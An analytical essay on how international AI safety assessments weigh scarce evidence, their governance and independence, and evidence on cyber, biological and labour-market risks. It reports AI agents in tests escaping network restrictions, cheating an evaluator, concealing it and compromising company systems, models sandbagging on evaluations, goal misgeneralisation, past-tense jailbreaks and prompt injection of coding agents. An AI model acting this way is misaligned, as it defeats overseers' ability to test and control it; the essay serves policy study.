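# International Assessment of Advanced AI Under Scientific Uncertainty: Making Policy Without a Large Evidence Base

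## Why assessments of advanced AI have little evidence to work with

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts synthesise existing research for governments without recommending policies. Since 2023, governments have asked international groups of scientists to assess advanced AI, particularly general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI means models and systems, like those behind ChatGPT, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The scientists have had little settled research to synthesise. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the longest-running of these efforts. Its first report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science".

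*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) states that policymakers "will often have to weigh potential benefits and risks of imminent AI advancements" without a large body of scientific evidence. It calls this an evidence dilemma. Acting early risks useless or harmful policy, while waiting for conclusive evidence risks harm that governments could have prevented.

The second full report in the series, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives an example of each error. Some current rules set a developer's obligations by the amount of computing power used to train a model. Developers have since made large gains by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, so a threshold written early and based on training may miss models that policymakers would have wanted to cover. Open-weight models illustrate the risk of waiting. Their developers publish the trained parameters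 for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model after release. A government that waits for proof of danger may therefore have no remedy by the time it gets that proof.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, a United Nations assessment from July 2026, describes a dilemma in which policymakers either decide now on insufficient scientific grounds or wait and perhaps lose the chance to intervene. Short versions of this dilemma tend to omit one half. The report's web page, for example, mentions only that the evidence may become clear too late to act on, which, read alone, is an argument for acting quickly.

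### The bodies and their reports

- **November 2023.** Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commission a shared scientific report on advanced AI.
- **May 2024.** Bengio and 74 other experts publish the interim report.
- **January 2025.** The first full *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- **August 2025.** The UN General Assembly, in resolution 79/325, creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members.
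- **February 2026.** The second full *International AI Safety Report* appears. It has a narrower subject, "emerging risks": those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities, some already documented and others still uncertain.
- **1 July 2026.** The UN panel releases its preliminary report, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Shorter briefs on single topics follow in September and November.

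The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, developed the four scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, that Bengio and colleagues used in February 2026. It also maintains a database of AI incidents.

The *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel's mandate is to be policy-relevant without being policy-prescriptive. A minister can learn from them that a harm is possible and how good the evidence for it is, but must still decide whether to act. The two bodies are also not fully independent. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which cited his February report when it described the evidence dilemma. Their agreement on that point should therefore count for less than two separate findings would.

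### Systems change faster than studies appear

The January 2025 report was already behind events when it was published. Writing had ended on 5 December 2024, and in the weeks before publication OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shared early results for a model named o3. It did far better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio wrote in a note at the front of the report that, on one test of abstract reasoning, o3 had made a breakthrough that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were finished.

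Scores on standard tests give a sense of how quickly AI is improving. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the best published result on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer show which of them is more capable, so researchers have to keep building new tests while they are trying to measure capabilities.

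Some questions take years to research, however large the budget. Tens of millions of people use "AI companion" apps, and researchers would have to follow users for years to learn how long-term use affects them. Bengio and colleagues found little research of that kind. By the time such a study ends, its participants will probably have moved on to different models. Legislation also falls behind, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

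### Developers hold the data

AI companies know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal tests. They disclose only part of this. Some of their reasons are good, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping the model secure, but secrecy can also hide training on material the company had no licence to use.

Outsiders cannot avoid this problem by building a comparable system themselves, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. The companies also have internal models more capable than anything they sell. Independent researchers are therefore usually not studying the most advanced system in existence.

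Safety testing depends on the same few firms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that companies largely design the methods by which others judge them, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties assess rigorously. It wrote that without an equivalent for AI, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

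The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since had to work with limited evidence itself. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, relies on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by the research organisation METR and the wider literature. The panel added that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

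Governments, like companies, keep some evidence secret. They classify much of the research on biological and chemical attacks, so a public assessment cannot draw on it. Still, legislators can do more about secrecy than about the other causes of thin evidence. For example, European Union rules will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

### The evaluation gap

Even with full access, testers could not reliably predict from pre-release tests how useful or risky a system would be in the world. The reports call this problem the evaluation gap.

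Evidence is limited partly because a model's test score may be weak evidence of how it would handle new problems of the same kind. The model can use a shortcut to reach the right answer on a multiple-choice test, or it may have memorised the answers if the test was in its training data.

A valid test score can also fail to predict how a model will behave in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found that models with strong test results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

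Test scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is, because real work is messier than a test. Safety tests are more likely to understate risks, because users will try things that the testers never thought of. Since the errors go in different directions, an assessor cannot correct for them just by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

Some models can now tell tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues reported that this had become more common during 2025, and that in experiments models had performed worse on evaluations than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging. This is worse than a shortage of tests because it makes the existing tests less informative. Suppose an inspector thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that safe models always pass. If the test catches nine in ten dangerous models, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe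 from 50% to 91%. If dangerous models behave well during the test, so that it catches only one in ten, a pass raises the probability to just 53%. The inspector may have no good way to tell which case she is in.

Agents make testing even harder. Evaluators can grade a chatbot's answer on its own, but an agent takes a long series of actions with tools, in an environment that other people and agents are also changing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that evaluators have to test the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, and that methods for this remain underdeveloped.

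### Rare and future harms have no frequency to count

Insurers price fire cover by counting past fires. Assessors can try something similar for AI harms that are common enough to count, such as scams and fabricated sexual images, although Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on their prevalence and severity were limited. No AI-assisted pandemic or permanent loss of human control over AI systems has yet occurred, so assessors have no past cases of these harms to count.

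The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the record of widely used general-purpose AI covers only about four years. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 53% every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of four years without one. By the usual 95% standard, the record alone therefore rules out only annual probabilities above about 53%. Hardly anyone believes the true figure is near that level, but they base this on evidence or arguments other than the record. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same each year, which is unrealistic because the systems are changing so fast. Assessors therefore rely on modelling exercises, laboratory experiments and theoretical arguments, and experts disagree about how well each of these applies to the real world.

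Relevant events usually happen only once, and a single event can support rival interpretations. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had treated the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident mainly as misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their developers did not intend. They saw a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability law is a tried remedy. The press release for the panel's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), included both interpretations. It called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", but presented as the graver worry that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The disagreement is largely about emphasis, but it matters for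 policy because one interpretation favours action through the courts and the other favours research on training. The incident cannot settle the disagreement because it involved both poor security and misbehaving agents. Several comparable incidents, including some at companies with good security, might settle it.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The causes above leave decision-makers in several positions that are useful to name separately. The reports use "risk" for any harm that might happen. In the stricter sense that matters for choosing a policy, risk means the probabilities are known. Uncertainty means they are unknown or experts dispute them. Ignorance means nobody has listed the outcome.

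Harmful responses from chatbots used for mental health support come close to risk in the strict sense. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. A health ministry can therefore estimate that a million similar interactions would produce about 90,000 harmful responses. The 9% rate holds only for models and interactions like those in the studies, and the models will have changed since then.

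In January 2025, Bengio reported that experts disagreed about the likelihood of loss of control within the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. Twenty months later, the UN panel still gave no probability or date for it, but was careful not to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

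The evidence is also uncertain on less dramatic subjects, such as employment. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took this contrast as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, and listed the labour market among subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

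Ignorance is best illustrated with past examples, because an outcome that someone can name is no longer unknown. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers discovered that just putting a request into the past tense could get round the refusal. A tester would have been unlikely to put that on a checklist before somebody tried it. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase "unknown unknowns" for the dangers from more capable systems that nobody is considering yet. Better data can turn uncertainty into measurable risk, but there is no data to collect on a harm that nobody has thought of. A wider search can help, for instance by paying outsiders to find faults, and so can general preparation that is useful whichever harm occurs, such as stronger critical infrastructure.

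## Setting up an assessment: authors, scope, approval and updates

Before scientists can weigh this evidence for governments, someone has to decide who writes the assessment, who can change the text, which subjects it covers, who pays for it and how often it appears. These decisions are recorded in front matter that most readers skip, but they determine much of what a minister will learn from the assessment.

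### Who writes and who approves

The chair and the writers hold most of the power over Bengio's reports. More than 30 people wrote the February 2026 edition, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to civil society groups and companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers, so developers commented on an assessment of their own products, but the writers decided which of the reviewers' comments to use.

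At the UN, the 40 panel members are the authors. The General Assembly appointed them from the Secretary-General's shortlist for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or anyone else. Their July 2026 report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments, follows a much more elaborate procedure. Its authors write long chapters, and outside experts and governments review successive drafts. Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers until they agree on every line. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them line by line.

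| | Last word on the text | Time for a full report | Government commitment to the findings | Where disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Chair and writers | About a year | None; nominees give technical feedback | In the text, where the writers choose to describe it |
| UN panel | The 40 members | Three months for the first report | None; members speak for themselves | In a general disclaimer, and in the text where members choose |
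| IPCC | Authors for the chapters, governments for the summary | Five to eight years | Member governments approve the summary | In the chapters, and sometimes in the record of the meeting |

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science later, because its own delegates agreed to the wording. It also lets governments remove what embarrasses them. In Berlin in April 2014, they cut charts grouping countries' emissions by income from an IPCC summary. The charts stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read. Anyone judging an assessment of this type should therefore compare the summary with the chapters to see what is missing.

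For AI, the bigger problem with government approval is time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued through six months of government review, the systems would be completing tasks about two to three times as long when the report came out. Government approval therefore makes little sense for a chapter on current capabilities, but it could still work for material that changes more slowly, such as definitions or a list of known gaps in the evidence.

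The UN panel avoided this delay partly because governments never settled how it should work. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and approval. Governments could not agree on a full set of principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution. This let the scientists move quickly in 2026, but it also allows governments to demand more control after a report they dislike.

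The UN panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the July report smooths over disagreements. This is largely fair. Readers cannot distinguish a sentence that all 40 members support from one that 25 support and 15 merely tolerate. The panel does list subjects on which the evidence is too weak for a confident conclusion, but that is different from telling readers where experts who have seen the same evidence disagree.

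Bengio's January 2025 report did better on loss of control, describing three camps of expert opinion. But its writers judged which views to include, and a reader cannot tell which other objections they heard and left out. One simple remedy for either body would be to let any author who rejects a major finding publish a short signed note beside it.

Besides Bengio, at least four other members of the UN panel had earlier worked on his reports as writers, senior advisers or government nominees.

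### What the assessment covers

Bengio's January 2025 report covered a wide range of harms. Under systemic risks alone, it had sections on the labour market, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition has only two sections under that heading, on the labour market and human autonomy, and also drops the section on bias.

Bengio and colleagues made this change after consultation, arguing that rigorous analysis is especially valuable for risks at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower report would complement other assessments, including the UN panel's. The first reason is a good one, but the second depended on work that nobody had yet done. The UN panel held its first meeting in March 2026, a month after Bengio's report appeared, and published its findings in July, covering seven domains in roughly 35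 pages. It listed the environment among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, partly because nobody measures AI's environmental effects in a standard way.

The executive summary should list the subjects the report excludes and point to the best current source on each. The 2025 report had a section on bias, but the 2026 report has none because the editors changed the report's scope, as they explained in a footnote. A labour minister who wants to know whether public job centres should use AI to rank applicants might conclude from the omission that bias had become a less serious problem.

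Neither of Bengio's full reports tries to assess benefits comprehensively. A health minister can learn from them how medical AI might fail, but not how many patients it might help. The UN panel covers both benefits and harms, reporting for example that radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. It defines a balanced analysis as one without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. This is a better standard than giving each side the same number of pages, because page counts don't show whether the benefits are larger than the harms.

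In Resolution 79/325, governments limited the UN panel's work to the non-military domain, so the July report does not address lethal autonomous weapons. The panel also treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate where it concerns the military. It can therefore examine whether an AI model would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether the same model would help an army do so. The exclusion probably made the resolution easier to pass, and it is not evidence that military risks are small.

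Scope also depends on definitions. The UN report describes AI systems, broadly, as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and continues a drift in official definitions since 2019. But the report states elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, so a careful reader will not miss the role people play. Salvaggio's concern about how the definition will be used is more persuasive, because legislators may copy it into law without the surrounding chapters.

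Tucker and colleagues also complained that the UN report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives less attention to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent panel members. The report has substantial material on human rights, children and neglected languages, so the imbalance is debatable. But the complaint is hard to answer because the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics. A page describing which subjects it considered, and why it gave some more space, would have helped.

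### Independence from governments, donors and companies

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. American diplomats argued that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate. Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would offer "rigorous, independent scientific insight" to all member states, whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

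The American objection was about the UN's authority over AI, but the panel cannot make rules. Its reports do feed directly into a UN dialogue on AI governance, so a government that wants the UN to stay out of that subject has some reason to oppose the panel, even if it thinks the scientists are excellent. Two of the 40 members are listed under the United States, so American scientists take part without their government's backing.

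Bengio's report may have a less visible form of the same problem. In January 2025 its advisory panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition names 29 countries with nominees, and the United States is not among them, though many of the writers still came from American institutions. A chair-led report can continue when a government reduces its involvement, but its findings may then have less influence in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

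According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, China urged the panel to make capacity-building a core issue during the February appointments. Ukraine supported the initiative but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

By November, the panel had been drawn into a wider argument about AI governance. A UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the subject, which also addressed support for the panel, by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The close vote does not show that support for the panel had collapsed since February. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the European Union objected because the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for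 Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

The UN panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, for financial contributions. Tucker and colleagues note that the July report does not state the amounts or conditions of these contributions, or include declarations of individual members' interests. They add that this is not evidence of capture.

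*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a September 2026 investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies that it assesses. Such ties are a serious matter for a body whose main asset is its independence, but they do not show that anyone altered a finding. The July report was also fairly critical of developers, especially over their control of safety testing. If donors do influence the panel, they may find it easier to affect its choice of subjects than individual sentences, which is another reason to publish how the panel makes that choice.

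Bengio's reports raise such questions too. The British government started the process, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat together with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition, citing Bengio's role as chair. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a research funding programme and leads a project that the programme funds. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed on its own, but objects that nobody has been shown to check the roles in combination.

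Tucker and colleagues describe how other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes a searchable database of experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review confidential forms. For a small panel with a large audience, published declarations seem the best choice, and they take little effort. Tech Policy Press, for example, which published the critique by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed in a single line that it had itself received Omidyar money.

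Much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies, so excluding everyone with industry ties would be a poor solution. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing up to three experts with such ties in each working group. Developers and other firms would have one advisory council, and civil society another. This would get companies' information to the authors without letting companies dominate the writing, as long as each working group has many more than three members.

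Staff also matter, because they organise the work and often help with drafts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments did not want to place the secretariat in the UN's technology office and hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, although people from several agencies served as rapporteurs. The panel added a useful protection by having its drafting staff answer to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation from the technology office, because it has its own policy mandate.

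### Updating between reports

At the doubling rates the UN panel cites, AI systems would handle tasks 20% to 40% longer two months after the writing stops, and three to eight times as long after a year. Those figures apply only to certain software tasks, but they illustrate why an annual report needs updates between editions.

Bengio faced this problem with the late o3 results in January 2025. Reopening the chapters would have required another round of review, which would probably have delayed the report past the Paris summit for which it was due. He instead wrote a chair's note, with a chart that marked the new scores separately. In the note, he named several risks that the results might affect, including cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control. He also said that nobody outside the company had information about o3's real-world performance, and that the results neither confirmed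 nor ruled out major new risks.

This was a sensible compromise. Readers learned about the results promptly and could see that the note was the chair's, not the reviewed work of 96 experts. But the note left the chapters unchanged, so readers had to work out for themselves which findings were out of date, which is a lot to ask of a minister's staff. A better note would go through the main findings and mark each as unchanged, weaker or in need of review.

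Later in 2025, Bengio's group began publishing short Key Updates between the full reports. The October update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. A short document on one subject needs fewer reviewers than a full report, so it can appear sooner and still involve more people than a note from the chair. But policymakers then have several documents with different dates. If an update contradicts the last full report, it has to say so plainly, or officials will keep quoting the older version.

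Resolution 79/325 allows the UN panel to publish thematic briefs. The July report listed possible subjects, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The panel was not bound by that list, and within months it published a brief on the AI agents that had compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. With only an annual report, governments would have waited until 2027 for the panel's view.

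Even good authors can make more mistakes when they work quickly. The UN panel wrote its July report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and planned to consult more widely with outside experts afterwards. The haste shows in the disclaimer, which describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". That mistake is harmless, but a similar one in a technical finding could do more damage, and outside reviewers are there to catch it.

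Political meetings set most of these deadlines. Bengio's reports preceded the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next annual report in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Ministers are more likely to read an assessment that arrives just before they meet. But AI companies release models on their own schedules, so a body with fixed publication dates also needs a rule for acting between them. It could commit in advance to review the relevant chapter within, say, six weeks of a serious incident or a large jump in capabilities, and to publish the result even if the chapter does not need to change.

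## Sorting the evidence for each risk

An assessment should show what kind of evidence supports each finding. Otherwise, a minister who reads that AI can help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons may not realize that the evidence for the two claims differs. Investigators have caught criminals using AI to attack computers, while the evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from written tests and harmless laboratory exercises.

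### What each kind of evidence can show

A recorded incident shows that something can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, but nobody knows how many they missed. If a later search found 160, the increase might be due to more deepfakes or to more people looking for them.

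Reporting rules also affect which incidents get recorded. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank cep, points out that the European Union's AI Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report serious incidents with the most powerful models applies only after that point. The agents that compromised Hugging Face's systems in 2026 ran on an unreleased model in an internal test, so there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the EU's AI Office. Companies run their most demanding tests at this stage, so a database built on these rules would miss some of the most informative incidents.

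Population data, such as payrolls, crime statistics and records of app use, cover enough people to show how large a change is, but they rarely identify the cause. For example, about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health. A health ministry can infer from this that many people could receive a bad answer, but not how many came to harm or whether users would have done better with a search engine.

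Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether AI caused a difference, because chance decides who gets it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice than pupils without one, and pupils whose chatbot gave guided hints did 127% better. But the ordinary chatbot group did worse on a later test of what they had learned, so measuring only practice would have made that chatbot look like a success. Trials also take months, their results come from particular people using particular models, and researchers cannot ethically use a real attack as the outcome.

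Laboratory tests show what a system can do under conditions the tester chose. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in material that coding agents read, and widely used agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Those tests did not measure what share of agents attackers could take over in ordinary offices.

Economists and statisticians use mathematical models to work out what follows from a set of assumptions. In one economic model, output rises about tenfold and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. This result is not evidence that machines will ever do that many tasks, even if the mathematics is correct.

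Theoretical arguments can identify a danger before there is anything to observe. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, worried about people losing control of machines long before anyone could build a machine that made this possible. Such arguments can't show how often a danger will occur, but experiments can test their predictions. For instance, theorists have argued that a system could learn the wrong goal if that goal happened to match the intended one during training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

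The best kind of evidence for an AI risk depends on the question. One well-documented incident is better than any randomised trial at showing that a harm is possible, and payroll data are better than either at showing how many people a change has affected. Medical researchers often rank randomised trials near the top, which suits the question of whether a drug works but is a poor guide here. It also matters who produced the evidence. Bengio's reports mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, and the sections on cyberattacks and biology contain many of these references.

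### Cyberattacks

The evidence that attackers use AI is strong. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that underground markets were selling ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, and that state-linked groups had used AI to study known vulnerabilities and write code for hacking tools. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions. Much of this evidence comes from companies monitoring their own users, so it misses attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

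It is harder to say whether AI has made attacks more common or more damaging. Identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year. These increases could come from AI, better detection or something else. Bengio and colleagues sensibly put the trend for each type of attack in one column and AI's likely contribution in another. They thought AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, where several sources reported attackers using it, but that its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited. Other chapters would benefit from the same layout.

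A summary can change the meaning of a laboratory result. The executive summary of the February report states that an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software" in a competition. The chapter explains that the organisers had introduced those vulnerabilities, although the AI systems also found some unintended ones. Organisers have to plant flaws to calculate a percentage, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a program contains. But the result does not mean that AI can find 77% of the flaws in an ordinary program.

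Later evidence removed most of the doubt about whether AI can find real software flaws. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July that advanced models had discovered many previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years. Firefox's developers used such models to help fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

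These fixes also show why it is hard to judge whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker with a similar model might have been the first to find any of the bugs that the Firefox developers fixed. Defenders have some advantages, since they can see their own source code and AI developers can give them the strongest models early, as happened in April 2026. But hospitals and power companies take time to install updates, and they need security tools that somebody has checked for quality, whereas attackers can use any tool that works some of the time.

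One of the February findings is already out of date. At the time, nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a whole real-world attack on its own, but in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident a few months later, no human directed the individual steps.

### Biological weapons

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with additional safeguards against biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues write that developers' tests "could not rule out" that new models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. OpenAI called its safeguards precautionary and said it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic also said its tests had not definitively shown that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold.

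A developer's statement that it "could not rule out" a danger reflects how thorough its test was as much as what the model can do. A company that asks three biologists to try a model for an afternoon can rule out almost nothing, because so brief a test would miss most dangerous models. A thorough test might rule out the danger for an equally capable model. The three developers' statements are therefore not three separate findings that AI helps novices make weapons. Adding safeguards may still have been the right decision, given how many people such a weapon could kill.

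AI models do very well on written tests of knowledge relevant to making a pathogen. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But making a pathogen also requires equipment, controlled materials and practical skill, and some experts think these requirements would still stop most novices.

An uplift study addresses this by measuring how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, and even publishing results on a closely related task might break national security law or a treaty, so they use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues found the results mixed. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but with small and perhaps unrepresentative groups of participants. In a more recent trial by Anthropic, a model without the relevant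 safeguards gave substantially more help than the internet alone with tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. That trial mainly tested planning, which a chatbot can help with more easily than laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one with access to AI models from mid-2025 and one with only the internet. Both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group.

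A null result like this is evidence that AI gives no help only if the trial would have detected an effect had there been one. The completion rates correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With such small numbers, the usual 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore can't distinguish a model that doubles a novice's chance of finishing from one that halves it.

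The trial gives more information about growing cells, because so many people in both groups succeeded. The 95% interval for the effect of AI on that task runs from about 2 percentage points worse to 29 points better. The researchers would have noticed if the models had enabled nearly every novice to grow cells, so the trial is evidence against a very large effect on that task, but a modest benefit remains quite possible.

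The trial has other limits. Better models have replaced those of mid-2025, and people have had more practice using them. The participants were novices, so the trial did not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, and experts disagree about which group is the greater concern. The trial also did not cover specialised AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. One survey found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

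In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The first statement is too strong. Written tests support it on knowledge, but Hong and colleagues found no clear effect of AI on whether novices could do the laboratory work. It would be more careful to say that AI gives novices expert-level advice, and that the best trial with mid-2025 models did not settle how much that advice helps them in a laboratory.

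### Jobs

There is much more data on jobs than on biological weapons, but the American and Danish findings that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI set side by side seem to conflict. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young Americans in exposed occupations. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could perform or help with many of its tasks, whether or not employers have started using AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Humlum and Vestergaard, reports near-zero effects in Denmark.

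Both results can be true, partly because the American figure describes a small group. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in exposed occupations. A 15% fall among them would reduce total employment in those occupations by only 1.2%, and employers could make up the difference by hiring a few more older workers. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has declined since late 2022 while older workers' has held steady or grown.

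The American fall is also relative, because it compares young people in exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones. If the number of young software developers fell by 5% while the number of young care assistants grew by 12%, the relative fall would be about 15%. A headline saying "AI destroys 15% of young people's jobs" would be wrong even if AI had caused the whole difference.

The studies also made different comparisons. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared occupations by their exposure to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of who used chatbots at work to official records of pay and hours. If a firm's experienced staff became so productive with AI that it stopped recruiting graduates, a comparison between its staff who use chatbots and those who don't would miss the graduates who lost out, because they never joined the firm.

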